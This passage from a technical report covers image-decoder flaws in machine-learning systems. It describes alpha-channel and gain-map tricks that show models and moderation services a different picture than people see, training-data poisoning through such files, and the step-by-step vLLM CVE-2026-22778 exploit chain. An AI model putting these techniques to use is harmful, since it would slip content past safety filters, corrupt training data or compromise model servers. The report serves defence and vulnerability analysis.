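The filter did not block the garbled faces because they were valid JPEGs that Pillow loaded normally. It tests only whether Pillow can open a file, so it can't detect when OpenCV would produce a different picture. It also runs every upload through Pillow's decoders, which have their own flaws.

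### How much decoders differ

Even with an ordinary JPEG, two decoders may produce slightly different pixels. A JPEG stores a picture as a set of frequencies, and some decoders use a faster, less exact calculation to turn them back into pixels. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, by training it with one decoder and testing it with another. The table shows the percentage of pictures that it classified correctly:

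| Decoder used in training | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.31 |
| OpenCV | 76.51 | 76.51 | 75.37 |
| FFmpeg | 75.73 | 75.66 | 76.32 |
| A random choice for each picture | 76.53 | 76.52 | 76.41 |

Switching between Pillow and OpenCV made almost no difference to accuracy, but switching from either to FFmpeg lowered it by about 1.1 percentage points. Training with a mixture of decoders removed nearly all of this drop. Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, made the drop from changing decoders larger. The choice of decoder hardly affected object detectors.

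These are averages over ordinary photographs, so they show how much accuracy an operator might lose by accident, but an attacker looks for the rare file for which two decoders produce completely different output.

Decoders also differ in which files they can handle. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) describes two small checks on 12 decoders. One decoder failed on all 276 WhatsApp JPEGs that contained an empty marker for compression tables, and the other 11 passed. Only OpenCV, Pillow and simplejpeg correctly converted a valid JPEG with four colour components to red, green and blue. If a safety filter skips files it can't open but the model's decoder can, the model receives unchecked pictures.

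Hackaday's *Parsing PNGs Differently* (2022) explains how David Buchanan made PNG files that showed one picture in Apple's software and an unrelated one in most other programs. Apple's software could split a PNG into pieces and decompress them at the same time, while most others decompressed the file from start to finish. Apple has since patched this, according to the copy of Buchanan's project page in Ecosyste.ms' *ambiguous-png-packer*.

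### Different pictures for people and models

Later attacks mostly used features that image formats offer on purpose. PNG and several other formats can store an alpha channel, which sets how opaque each pixel is. A browser blends the pixel with the page behind it:

visible brightness = alpha × stored brightness + (1 − alpha) × background brightness

Suppose black is 0, white is 1, and an attacker stores a dark grey pixel of 0.2 with an alpha of 0.25. On a white page, a person sees 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, a light grey. A program that discards the alpha channel passes 0.2 to the model. By choosing an alpha value for every pixel, the attacker can put two unrelated pictures in one file.

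Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of them discarded the alpha channel, which stores transparency. One of their images showed people a 20 mph speed limit, but ChatGPT read it as 75. They report a success rate of 100% over 6,500 images. This result reflects file handling more than the models themselves, because the models received a clear picture and described it correctly.

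The method works only if the hidden picture is at least as dark as the visible one at every point, because blending with white can only lighten a pixel. It also works only in grey areas, because a single alpha value applies to all three colours, but that still covers X-rays and the numbers on some road signs. Traces of the hidden picture may also appear if someone views the file on a grey background instead of white.

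*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extended the attack to object detection in video. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) instead used gain maps, which tell a high dynamic range (HDR) display how to adjust the brightness of each part of a picture. Software that ignores the gain map gets the standard version. On a set of sexual images, the attack got past six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models every time. Viewers see a different picture only if their software and screen apply the gain map.

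vLLM had three mismatches of this kind, listed together as CVE-2026-12491. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) dates the advisory to June 2026, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) gives the details:

- vLLM handled ordinary alpha channels correctly, but PNG has a second way to mark transparency, called tRNS. vLLM ignored it, so parts of a picture that people couldn't see became solid for the model.
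- Cameras often store a photograph sideways or upside down, with an EXIF tag that tells software how to turn it. vLLM ignored the tag.
- vLLM loaded only the first frame of a GIF or animated PNG, so the model never saw the rest.

The flaw affects versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 and has a medium CVSS score of 4.8. It received a CVE number, which shows some change in attitude since 2017, when Stevens and colleagues could not get one for bugs that only changed a program's answers.

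It is easy to overlook an image's EXIF orientation tag. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that the study's own software ignored it. Of the 726 test images, 121 needed rotating or flipping, and the error affected 7% to 28% of the images in the pilot experiments. The code had to be corrected in 13 places.

Attackers can also hide a picture by exploiting resizing. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automatically generated images whose content changed when a program shrank them. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, copies one original pixel for each new one. Reducing a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224 uses only 50,176 of its 12 million pixels, or 0.4%. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the model's entire input, while the full-size photograph looks almost the same.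 Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, developed a defence that they say prevents every variant of this attack.

A server can also mix up two images after decoding both correctly. vLLM gave each image a hash, a short value calculated from its data, so that it could reuse earlier work on the same image. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), vLLM calculated the hash from the pixel bytes but not the dimensions. A 30×100 image and a 100×30 image with the same bytes could therefore have the same hash, and vLLM could use its stored results for the wrong one. To affect someone else's answer, an attacker would have to predict the bytes of that person's image, which is feasible for a widely shared image but not for a private photograph.

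### Poisoned training data

Attackers poison training data by adding wrong or misleading examples, and differences between decoders can hide those examples from the people who check them. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) describes an image file that people see as an aeroplane but a vision model receives as a baby carriage. Someone who opens the file in an image viewer would label it "aeroplane", and a model trained on it would learn to classify a baby carriage as an aeroplane. Rechecking the label in the same viewer wouldn't reveal the error.

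In 2017, Xiao and colleagues raised the possibility that attackers could poison training data by exploiting differences between how a framework and ordinary desktop viewers parse images. They had seen such differences but gave no examples and didn't test whether poisoning worked. Xia and Chen also list data poisoning among the uses of their attack. The attacker has to guess how the victim will load the files, which is easier now that many systems are known to discard the alpha channel.

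If a model trained on such files later makes mistakes, its developers may blame a lack of training data. Xiao and colleagues point out that the two causes are hard to tell apart. To find the hidden pictures, the developers would have to look at the images after their training program has decoded and resized them, rather than at the original files.

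## How the flaws are found and what the counts show

Many decoder flaws are found by fuzzing, which uncovered most of the flaws that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2017. Since early 2026, AI models have also been finding them, and the number of published flaws in Pillow has risen sharply. The totals depend heavily on who was searching and how.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Feeding random bytes to a decoder achieves little, because the decoder rejects nearly every file within the first few bytes. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as American Fuzzy Lop, record which parts of the program each input runs and use that record to decide what to try next:

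1. The tester supplies some small, valid files in the right format, along with a harness, a short program that passes a file's bytes to the decoder.
2. The fuzzer picks a file and alters it, for example by flipping bits, replacing a number with a very large one, or repeating a block of data.
3. The harness runs the decoder on the altered file. The tester has built this copy of the decoder with extra code that checks every memory access and records which branches run.
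4. If the decoder crashes, takes too long or uses too much memory, the fuzzer saves the file for a person to examine.
5. If nothing goes wrong but the file reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. It discards the rest and returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Step 5 greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a decoder checks a four-byte signature one byte at a time. Guessing all four bytes together takes about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts. With coverage guidance, the fuzzer keeps a file with a correct first byte, because that file reaches the second check, and then builds on it. At 256 attempts per byte, the whole signature takes about 1,024 attempts. A real fuzzer needs more, because it also changes other parts of the file.

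The memory checks matter because a small overflow often does no visible damage. AddressSanitizer catches such overflows by putting a forbidden zone around each block of memory. Docker's *CVE 2026 59197* includes AddressSanitizer's report on the overflow in Pillow's rank filters. The report points to line 99 of `Filter.c`, so a developer can start there instead of working backwards from a crash that happened much later.

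Checksums make fuzzing harder. A PNG contains several, so almost any alteration makes the file invalid. Testers usually turn off the checksum test in the copy of the library they fuzz. The flaws they find this way are still real, because an attacker can calculate the correct checksums for a crafted file.

The harness also limits what a fuzzer can find. A harness that only opens files and loads their pixels never calls Pillow's `thumbnail` function, so it can't trigger the lossless JPEG overflow, CVE-2026-112403. A harness for libjpeg-turbo alone would also miss that flaw, because the mistake is in the size of Pillow's buffer.

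Coverage guidance is of little use for fuzzing the neural network itself. A decoder takes different branches depending on the format, colour type and compression method, but an image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, just with different numbers. The first picture therefore runs nearly all the code, and later ones add little coverage to guide the fuzzer.

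The framework's individual operations are a better target because they must handle arrays of many shapes and types. Lai and colleagues mention IvySyn, a tool that fuzzes these operations directly with values of the expected types.

### OSS-Fuzz and findings without a CVE

A decoder needs continuous fuzzing because developers keep changing its code. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this free for open-source projects. Each project supplies harnesses and build instructions, and Google's machines fuzz the current source code. When a file causes a failure, the service reduces it to a smaller file that still triggers the problem, groups the failure with similar ones and reports it privately to the developers. It later reruns the file to check whether a code change has fixed the flaw. The report normally becomes public after the fix, or after 90 days if there is no fix.

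OSS-Fuzz can also automatically produce a public OSV record for a failure that looks like a security flaw, as it did for OSV-2025-219, the OpenJPEG overflow in Pillow's wheels. To get a CVE number, someone has to request it from an organisation authorised to assign one, and developers who fix a bug as part of their routine work may never do so. A flaw can then be missing from the CVE list even though its OSV record, which attackers can also read, identifies the faulty function and the repair.

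### AI-assisted discovery in 2026

According to the advisory that The Hacker News quotes, Anthropic found the lossless JPEG overflow by using its AI model Claude to study open-source software, and the security company Ada Logics confirmed it by hand. OSS-Fuzz had been testing Pillow since at least 2022 without detecting it.

A person or model can find this kind of flaw by reading source code, without first finding an input that triggers it. The evidence is a missing comparison in Pillow's code, and GitLab's copy of the advisory explains it by tracing the function calls in order. The credit to Anthropic doesn't describe Claude's method, which may have combined reading the code with running tests.

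The same effort covers many other projects. In February 2026 The Hacker News reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. One of Anthropic's records, ANT-2026-5ETTYD84, concerns libjpeg-turbo, so the search includes a decoder that Pillow uses as well as Pillow's own code. That total is hard to compare with counts of published advisories, because it doesn't show how many of the flaws each project's developers accepted and fixed.

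GitLab lists 31 of Pillow's own advisories that appear to belong to version 13.0.0. Sixteen of them share an unusual layout and refer to the same snapshot of Pillow's source code, which suggests that one person or team searched the whole library systematically. The layout doesn't show whether they used AI, and the advisory for Claude's JPEG finding has a different layout.

Someone still has to check every report. *Security* (hugovk, 2026), a post about CPython, the standard version of Python, describes a huge increase in security reports. The response team closes many as ordinary bugs and many others as no bug at all. CPython had fewer than 20 CVEs in every year from 2007 to 2024 and just over 20 in 2025. Partway through 2026, it had passed 20 and was on course for about 65. These counts leave out the rejected reports, which also take up the team's time.

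Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) cites Seth Larson, Python's security developer in residence, for the threefold rise in CVEs for Python and pip. The story links to hugovk's post, which uses Larson's chart, so the two are not independent evidence. Anthropic is paying for another security developer, which may help Python's response team, but Pillow and the native libraries have their own maintainers.

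### Pillow's advisories by release

Pillow's *11.3.0 (2025-07-01)* (2025) describes a single flaw, the overflow in the encoder for DDS textures. Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) lists five, including an integer overflow that a font could cause by specifying enormous spacing between characters. Later releases fixed many more:

| Pillow release | Date | Flaws fixed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
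| 11.3.0 | 1 July 2025 | 1 | Pillow |
| 12.1.1 | 11 February 2026 | 1 | Pillow |
| 12.2.0 | 1 April 2026 | 5 | Pillow |
| 12.3.0 | 1 July 2026 | 13 | Pillow |
| 13.0.0 | 16 October 2026 | 40 | TrustList |

The last figure consists of TrustList's 39 advisories plus the one for the bundled OpenJPEG.

Totals depend on how the flaws are counted. The release notes for 12.3.0 have only 11 security headings, because one heading covers three flaws in the handling of fonts. GitLab, by contrast, has separate advisories for several weaknesses in Pillow's PDF code that are combined in CVE-2026-112895. vuln.today lists 41 CVEs for Pillow, although the five releases in the table fixed 60 flaws.

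Counts of critical flaws are no more reliable, because the same flaw can receive different severity ratings. CVE-2026-112900 lets an attacker who controls the name of an EPS file run commands through Ghostscript. Pillow's maintainers rated it moderate because the attacker must control the filename, but its CVE record lists a score of 9.2 out of 10, as The Hacker News reports.

Yearly totals can mislead too, because a database may sort flaws by the date they were entered into it. GitLab lists a temporary-file flaw under 2022, although Pillow had fixed it eight years earlier in version 2.3.1.

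Most of the flaws published in October were old. vuln.today lists the first affected version for 13 of the flaws it dates to 19 October 2026. Only one of these was introduced in version 12.0.0, from October 2025. The other 12 date back to version 10.0.0, from July 2023, or earlier. One of them, in the reader for MSP, an early Microsoft Paint format, goes back to version 4.1.0. It allowed a file's decompressed data to exceed the image's declared size, which could use up the server's memory.

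A few people can account for much of a release's total. Of the 13 flaws in 12.3.0, the Pillow project credits four to a reporter called Seratov and four to Rahul Singh, three of those jointly with someone called Dinesh. If they had chosen a different library that spring, Pillow's count would probably have been much lower, even though its code would have been just as vulnerable.

### Older studies of machine learning software

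Researchers tried to count flaws in machine learning software well before the searches of 2026. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but their methods show what such counts include.

Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues studied TensorFlow, PyTorch, NumPy, SciPy, pandas, scikit-learn and mlpack in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*. They searched each project's code changes up to 1 September 2021 for security-related words and found 5,609 candidates. They read these and kept 683 as vulnerability fixes, including 250 in TensorFlow and 149 in NumPy.

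Memory management accounted for 33% of the 683 flaws, numerical errors for 28.9% and buffer errors for 14%. The memory management category is less alarming than its name suggests, because 133 of its 226 cases were memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. A leak can crash a server that runs for weeks, but it doesn't let an attacker overwrite memory. About 22% of the 683 flaws led to unexpected results, roughly as many as led to crashes.

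Only 11 cases, or 1.6%, involved third-party libraries. This category covers developers who used a wrong or outdated version of another library's functions, so even these cases were mostly not decoder flaws.

Lai and colleagues found 3,049 vulnerabilities in a similar search of five frameworks. Two researchers classified the results separately and settled their disagreements. Around 30% involved poor control of resources such as memory, and about a quarter involved input that the code failed to check. The category closest to a flawed dependency, "reliance on uncontrolled component", accounted for about 4%.

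The team that counted the 683 flaws also tested whether static analysis, which examines source code without running it, could find such mistakes. *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, covers 410 known flaws from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and mlpack. The largest group was integer overflows, with 86. The researchers ran five free tools on the files from before each repair, kept the warnings that pointed to the repaired lines, and checked those by hand.

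The tools detected very few of the 410, and the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its summary gives 5, or 1.2%, with the percentage misprinted as 0.01%. Its results section gives 4, and its table of detections lists six different files. Flawfinder and RATS made all of these detections, while Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang static analyzer made none. False alarms were common. Only 3 of Flawfinder's 50 warnings about one type of buffer overflow were correct.

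Flawfinder and RATS mainly search the code's text for C functions known to be risky, but those functions were not the main source of the flaws, which tended to follow more complicated patterns. Cppcheck missed a flaw in TensorFlow's PNG reader. When a malformed file caused an error, the reader returned immediately without freeing the memory it had allocated for decoding. To catch this, a tool would have to recognize TensorFlow's own function for freeing that memory and trace the early return.

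Shiri Harzevili and colleagues contrast this with an earlier test by Lipp and colleagues, in which such tools found between 20% and 53% of the flaws in 27 ordinary software projects. The two tests used different flaws and different rules for deciding whether a tool had found one, so machine learning code may not fully explain the gap. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also count logic and performance problems as vulnerabilities, so the 410 are not all security flaws. A framework may be unsafe even if these five tools find nothing wrong with it.

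### From counts to risk

Lai and colleagues' comparison of TensorFlow and PyTorch shows why software should not be ranked by its CVE count. TensorFlow had 407 CVEs and PyTorch had 1. When the researchers searched both projects' code changes, they found 2,154 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and 217 in PyTorch, a ratio of about 10 to 1. TensorFlow's flaws were much more visible because it was the only one of the five frameworks that kept its own list of security advisories.

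Even the ratio of 10 to 1 may be too high. The researchers tuned their search terms on TensorFlow's advisories, so the terms probably match how its developers describe fixes. A project whose developers write "handle empty input" instead of "prevent crash" would appear safer in such a search.

The share of flaws in dependencies varies just as much with the method. All 15 of the CVEs that Xiao and colleagues obtained in 2017 were in dependencies, compared with 1.6% of the 683 flaws in the later study. Xiao and colleagues tested the packages underneath the frameworks, whereas the later study was based only on code changes in the libraries it covered. An operator can't use either percentage to work out how much of a model server's risk comes from its decoders.

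Risk can fall even when the count of reported flaws is high. Upgrading from Pillow 12.3.0 to 13.0.0 removes dozens of old flaws at once, but anyone who stays on 12.3.0 still has them after their details have become public. A library with no advisories may be carefully written, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

Two independent searches of the same code would give a better idea of how many flaws remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations:

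estimated total = flaws found by A × flaws found by B ÷ flaws found by both

If two teams each find 20 flaws and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, and the teams have already found 30 of them. If only 2 are the same, the estimated total is 200, and the teams have found 38. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams with similar fuzzers or AI models tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires projects to publish duplicate reports, which they usually merge into a single advisory.

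## How a video request could take over a vLLM server

A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, let a stranger run commands on some servers by sending them the web address of a video. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 and has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. It became public on 2 February 2026, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*.

The attack uses a heap buffer overflow in FFmpeg that lets a crafted video overwrite memory. An error message from Pillow helps the attacker exploit the overflow by revealing a memory address. The most detailed account is the vLLM project's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reproduces.

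### From a web address to a decoder

vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, in which a message can include the address of a video alongside the user's question. The crafted video reaches the faulty code in four steps:

1. The attacker puts a MOV file on a website and sends its address to vLLM.
2. vLLM downloads the file and keeps its bytes in memory.
3. vLLM passes the bytes to OpenCV's `VideoCapture`, using the first suitable backend that can read video from memory. In typical builds this is FFmpeg.
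4. FFmpeg finds that the frames are JPEG 2000 pictures and starts its JPEG 2000 decoder.

A MOV file can hold frames in many formats, and FFmpeg picks the decoder to match the file, so an operator who expects only ordinary phone videos still exposes the JPEG 2000 decoder. Few people would send a chatbot a JPEG 2000 video, since the format is mostly used in digital cinema and archives.

This FFmpeg is the 5.1-series copy bundled in OpenCV's Python wheel. According to Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*, vLLM read video with a package called decord before switching to OpenCV. That switch may be why the affected versions start at 0.8.3.

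### A large plane in a small buffer

Video formats usually store brightness separately from colour. The brightness values form one array, or plane, called Y, and the colour values form two more, called U and V. People see less detail in colour than in brightness, so many files store U and V at half the width and height of Y, which gives each a quarter as many values.

A JPEG 2000 file can also contain a channel definition box, a small table that says which plane is which. The crafted file uses this table to swap Y and U. FFmpeg followed the table, but it had allocated the buffers for the usual order, so it wrote the full-size brightness plane into the buffer for a quarter-size colour plane. For a frame of width W and height H, with one byte per value, the advisory gives the size of the overflow as:

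W × H − (W ÷ 2) × (H ÷ 2) = 0.75 × W × H bytes

A frame of 150 by 64 pixels has 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes of brightness data. The colour buffer they are written to holds 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes, so 7,200 bytes land outside it. Doubling both the width and the height quadruples the overflow. The attacker therefore controls how far the write goes, and the bytes written come from the attacker's picture.

The formula is only approximate because decoders often pad each row to a convenient length. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, an AI-generated summary of Google's advisory on the FFmpeg flaw, gives an example with a frame of 64 by 32 pixels. The formula predicts an overflow of 1,536 bytes, but Wiz gives 1,024. Its buffer sizes, 2,127 bytes for Y and 1,103 for U, explain the difference. They fit a decoder that pads each 32-byte colour row to 64 bytes and adds 79 spare bytes to each buffer:

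- Y needs 32 × 64 + 79 = 2,127 bytes.
- U needs 16 × 64 + 79 = 1,103 bytes.
- The difference is 16 rows of 64 bytes, or 1,024 bytes.

### Which JPEG 2000 decoder is at fault

The vLLM advisory names FFmpeg as the source of the flaw in some places and libopenjp2, the OpenJPEG library, in others. FFmpeg can decode JPEG 2000 with its own decoder or with OpenJPEG, and the two don't behave identically. Härdin (2020), in *libopenjpeg decoder not correctly setting the pixel format for cinema JP2K wrapped*, quotes a user who found that FFmpeg recognised the colour format of cinema files with its own decoder but not with OpenJPEG. An operator needs to know whether the flaw is in FFmpeg or OpenJPEG, because updating OpenJPEG won't repair FFmpeg's code.

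The evidence points strongly to a flaw in FFmpeg's own decoder that was already catalogued as CVE-2025-9951. CVE Program's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) places that overflow in `jpeg2000dec`, FFmpeg's decoder, and names the same channel definition box. Wiz describes the same mistake, with brightness data written into a colour plane. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* also states that the vLLM flaw depends on CVE-2025-9951.

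OpenCV's build instructions support this too. FFmpeg includes OpenJPEG only if the build enables it, and GitHub's *Dockerfile_aarch64*, a build file for OpenCV's ARM wheels, enables OpenSSL and the video library libvpx but not OpenJPEG. That file is older and builds FFmpeg 4.4.1, so it doesn't prove what the wheels with FFmpeg 5.1 contained. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an advisory on a later vLLM flaw, also attributes the overflow to libopenjp2, but in passing and without evidence. The overflow is separate from the one in Pillow's wheels, which is in OpenJPEG's code for reading tile headers.

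Michael Niedermayer, an FFmpeg developer, added support for this box to FFmpeg's decoder in 2013 (Niedermayer (2013), in *jpeg2000dec*). Three years later he added more checks to stop a crafted file from causing an out-of-bounds access (Niedermayer (2016), in *avcodec/jpeg2000dec*). Andy Nguyen of Google found the 2025 overflow. Google reported it on 4 August, and Niedermayer's patch is dated the next day (Niedermayer (2025), in *fix j2k cdef out of array*). With the patch, FFmpeg applies the channel definitions while choosing the frame's pixel format, so it accounts for a swap before filling the planes.

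### From an overflow to a command

To gain control, an attacker has to overwrite an address that the program will later jump to. One such address is a function pointer, which stores the location of a function so that the program can call it later. FFmpeg keeps a record for each of its buffers, and the record contains a pointer to the function that should release the buffer. If one of these records lies just after the colour buffer, the overflow can replace the pointer. When FFmpeg later tries to release that record's buffer, the program jumps to the address that the attacker supplied.

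The attacker can use code that the server has already loaded. Nearly every Linux program loads the C library, which includes a function for running system commands. The attack in the advisory directs the program to that function, and the command runs with the server's privileges.

The advisory gives one example of a record an attacker could overwrite and says that others would work. What lies after the buffer depends on how the software was built and which blocks of memory it has recently allocated and freed, so an attack that works on one server may only crash another.

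### The address in the error message

ASLR makes this much harder because the attacker needs the C library's address to fill in the pointer, and that address changes each time the server starts. According to the advisory, the address has about 4 billion possible values.

vLLM gave most of the answer away in an error message. If an uploaded image is not a valid picture, Pillow raises an error saying that it cannot identify the image file. In vLLM the "file" is a Python object that holds the uploaded bytes in memory. Python's default description of such an object includes its type and its memory address, and Pillow puts that description into its message. vLLM returned the whole message to the client, so anyone who sent a broken image received an address on the server's heap.

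According to the advisory, the leaked address lies about 10.33 gigabytes before the C library. The distance isn't known exactly, but it narrows the library's possible positions from 4 billion to about 8. It probably also varies between builds, so an attacker may have to work it out again for each version of the software.

A Python developer could easily overlook this leak, because the message is useful for debugging and a memory address is harmless in a program that only its owner uses. The address becomes sensitive when a server sends it to strangers and also runs native code with a memory-safety flaw.

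### Why the attack needs both flaws

An attacker with only the leak learns where an object sits in memory but can't read or change anything there. With only the overflow, they can probably crash the server, but to run a command they would have to guess the library's address, and a wrong guess will usually end the process.

Suppose the server restarts after each crash and gets new random addresses. Without the leak, each attempt has a chance of about 1 in 4 billion. If the server needs 70 seconds to load a large model, as in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, 4 billion attempts would take almost 9,000 years. With the leak, the attacker asks for a fresh address after each restart and has a chance of 1 in 8:

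chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (7 ÷ 8)ⁿ

After 5 attempts the chance of success is 49%, and after 20 it is 93%. Twenty restarts take about 23 minutes. An operator might see only a server that keeps crashing and recovering. These figures hold only if the right record always lies after the buffer, so a real attack could take longer.

The public ratings reflect this difference. Google gave the FFmpeg overflow a score of 7.2 and rated the attack as complex. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged that attackers could not readily automate it. But CISA judged that they could readily automate the vLLM attack, according to the CVE Program's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026).

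Linux distributions also treated the overflow as a modest problem. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* labels it a "Minor issue" and postpones the fix until new FFmpeg releases. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for Ubuntu 24.04 but none for 22.04, because adapting the patch to that older version of FFmpeg would have been "too intrusive". Those decisions may be reasonable for a desktop video player, but a model server downloads and decodes strangers' videos automatically, and vLLM also supplied the memory address an attacker needed to exploit the overflow.

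### Which servers were exposed

The full attack requires a server that can download the attacker's file and runs an affected version of vLLM with a model that accepts video. The advisory says that deployments without such a model are not affected, so a server that handles only text or still images may have the same faulty FFmpeg installed but give an attacker no way to reach it.

An attacker may not need to log in. vLLM doesn't require authentication by default, whether the operator installs it with pip or uses the Docker image. An operator can set an API key, a secret that clients must send with each request. But according to the advisory, the attack still works through a route called `invocations`, which processes the video before checking the key. The advisory doesn't explain why the route does this. An operator can test for the problem by sending the route an ordinary request without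 a key.

OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports that vLLM has more than 3 million downloads a month. That figure doesn't show that millions of servers are at risk, because downloads aren't a count of machines and many vLLM servers run models that don't accept video. The sources give no count of servers that met all the conditions.

CISA recorded no known exploitation on 3 February 2026, but that was only one day after the flaw became public, so the entry does not cover later attacks. The advisory describes the exploit in enough detail that a skilled attacker could probably have reconstructed it.

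### What the three fixes changed

The advisory lists three pull requests, or proposed code changes, as fixes:

- **31987** added a function called `sanitize_message`, which removes memory addresses from error messages before they reach the client. It dates from 9 January 2026.
- **32319** was part of the same repair. The two changes together applied the function in four places where vLLM's OpenAI-style interface handles errors, according to the later advisory in OSV.
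- **32668** moved vLLM to a newer version of OpenCV, to replace the faulty FFmpeg.

There is good reason to doubt the claim, made by both OX Security and Miggo's *CVE-2026-22778*, that the new OpenCV contained a repaired FFmpeg. An issue on GitHub reports that version 4.13.0.92 of OpenCV's Python wheels still contained FFmpeg 5.1.6, released in 2024. OpenCV's developers had changed their build instructions to FFmpeg 8.0.1 on 6 January 2026, but the machines that built the wheels had apparently kept using an old, stored build image. The issue lists the files in a wheel for ARM processors, and the main decoding library has a version number from the 5.1 series.

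That evidence directly covers only one wheel. The issue reports the same problem in the other wheels of that version but doesn't show their contents. It also doesn't examine 4.13.0.90. According to OpenCV's *Releases*, that wheel came out on 15 January. It was the only 4.13 wheel available when vLLM 0.14.1 came out, since 4.13.0.92 followed on 3 February. An earlier wheel from the same build system seems unlikely to have had a newer FFmpeg, but this is a guess.

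Sources also disagree about whether FFmpeg fixed the 5.1 series. In May 2026 the Fedora packager Dominik Mierzejewski commented on a bug report by Suckevicz (2025), *CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg*, that FFmpeg 7.1.2 had the fix and that 5.1 still seemed to be affected. But a copy of FFmpeg's source code shows that the fix was added to an older branch on 14 August 2025, and the file dates suggest that this branch is 5.1. Debian lists 5.1.7 as vulnerable, but it also lists 7.1.2 as vulnerable, so its list may be out of date. The dispute doesn't matter much for the OpenCV wheel, because FFmpeg 5.1.6 came out before anyone had written the fix.

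An operator should therefore check the FFmpeg files inside the installed OpenCV package. In June 2026, pip still installed version 4.13.0.92 of the package, so the problem continued past the winter.

After the move to OpenCV 4.13, vLLM crashed at startup on some systems with FIPS mode, a US government setting that allows only approved cryptography, because the OpenCV wheel contained an old copy of OpenSSL. rdwj (2026), in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*, explains that operators couldn't go back to OpenCV 4.12 without losing the fix for CVE-2026-22778. rdwj proposed installing OpenCV only for users who want video, since most vLLM servers handle text. A vLLM developer replied in April 2026 that vLLM still needed OpenCV to decode video. The developers had briefly made another package, PyAV, the default but switched back because of its licence.

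A program that doesn't need video can leave out FFmpeg. The developers of Unstructured, a tool for extracting text from documents, replaced OpenCV's public wheels with their own build without FFmpeg. This removed 14 known FFmpeg flaws from their container image, and the tool could still read documents. A server that accepts video still needs a video decoder, so it has to use a patched one.

### The leak that the fixes missed

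The fix to vLLM's error messages was also incomplete. Security researcher Kai Aizen found five places where vLLM still sent unfiltered messages to clients. This flaw is tracked separately as CVE-2026-54236 and affects versions up to 0.23.0.

vLLM had a general error handler that removed addresses, but it only saw errors that no other code had caught. Six days after the first repair, developers added an interface in the style of Anthropic's API. Its code caught errors itself and returned the text directly, so the messages never reached the general handler. In March another developer repeated the pattern in a function that counts the tokens in a request. The other places were in the code for streamed answers and for live speech recognition.

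A broken image sent to the Anthropic-style interface produced the same message with the same kind of address. NVD lists 0.23.1rc0, a test release, as the first fixed version. Aizen recommended filtering every outgoing error in one place, so that a new interface would be covered even if its author didn't know about the problem. Aizen also noted that the filter recognised only one address format and could miss others.

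Some servers may therefore have been vulnerable to both halves of the attack even after their operators installed the official fix. vLLM versions with the new interface, up to 0.23.0, could leak an address, and an OpenCV wheel with FFmpeg 5.1.6 could supply the overflow. This is an inference from separate reports, since the sources describe no test of the two together on one server. Updating vLLM to a version after 0.23.0 closes those leaks, and replacing the old FFmpeg removes the overflow.

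### What each CVE number covers

The CVE record for the vLLM attack is easy to misread because its title mentions only the leaked address and it classifies the flaw as CWE-532, sensitive information written to a log file. (CWE is a standard list of software weaknesses.) That category doesn't fit even the leak very well, since the address leaked in a message sent to the client. Red Hat's part of the record uses CWE-209, error messages that contain sensitive information. GitHub's original advisory also lists CWE-122, heap buffer overflow, according to GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026).

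The 9.8 score is for the complete attack. A later leak of the same kind, CVE-2026-54236, received a 5.3 in its advisory because a leaked address does limited harm without another flaw.

| | CVE-2025-9951 | CVE-2026-22778 | CVE-2026-54236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | FFmpeg | vLLM | vLLM |
| What the record describes | the overflow | the leak, as part of the full attack | the leaks that remained |
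| Score | 7.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| First fixed version | 8.0, or 7.1.2 in the older series | 0.14.1 | 0.23.1rc0 |

A scanner that compares vLLM's version with the record for CVE-2026-22778 will stop warning once the operator installs 0.14.1. It won't detect an old FFmpeg in the OpenCV wheel unless it also checks for CVE-2025-9951 and can inspect the bundled files. An operator also can't tell from the FFmpeg record, which rates the flaw 7.2, that their model server makes it much easier to exploit.

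### What an attacker could reach

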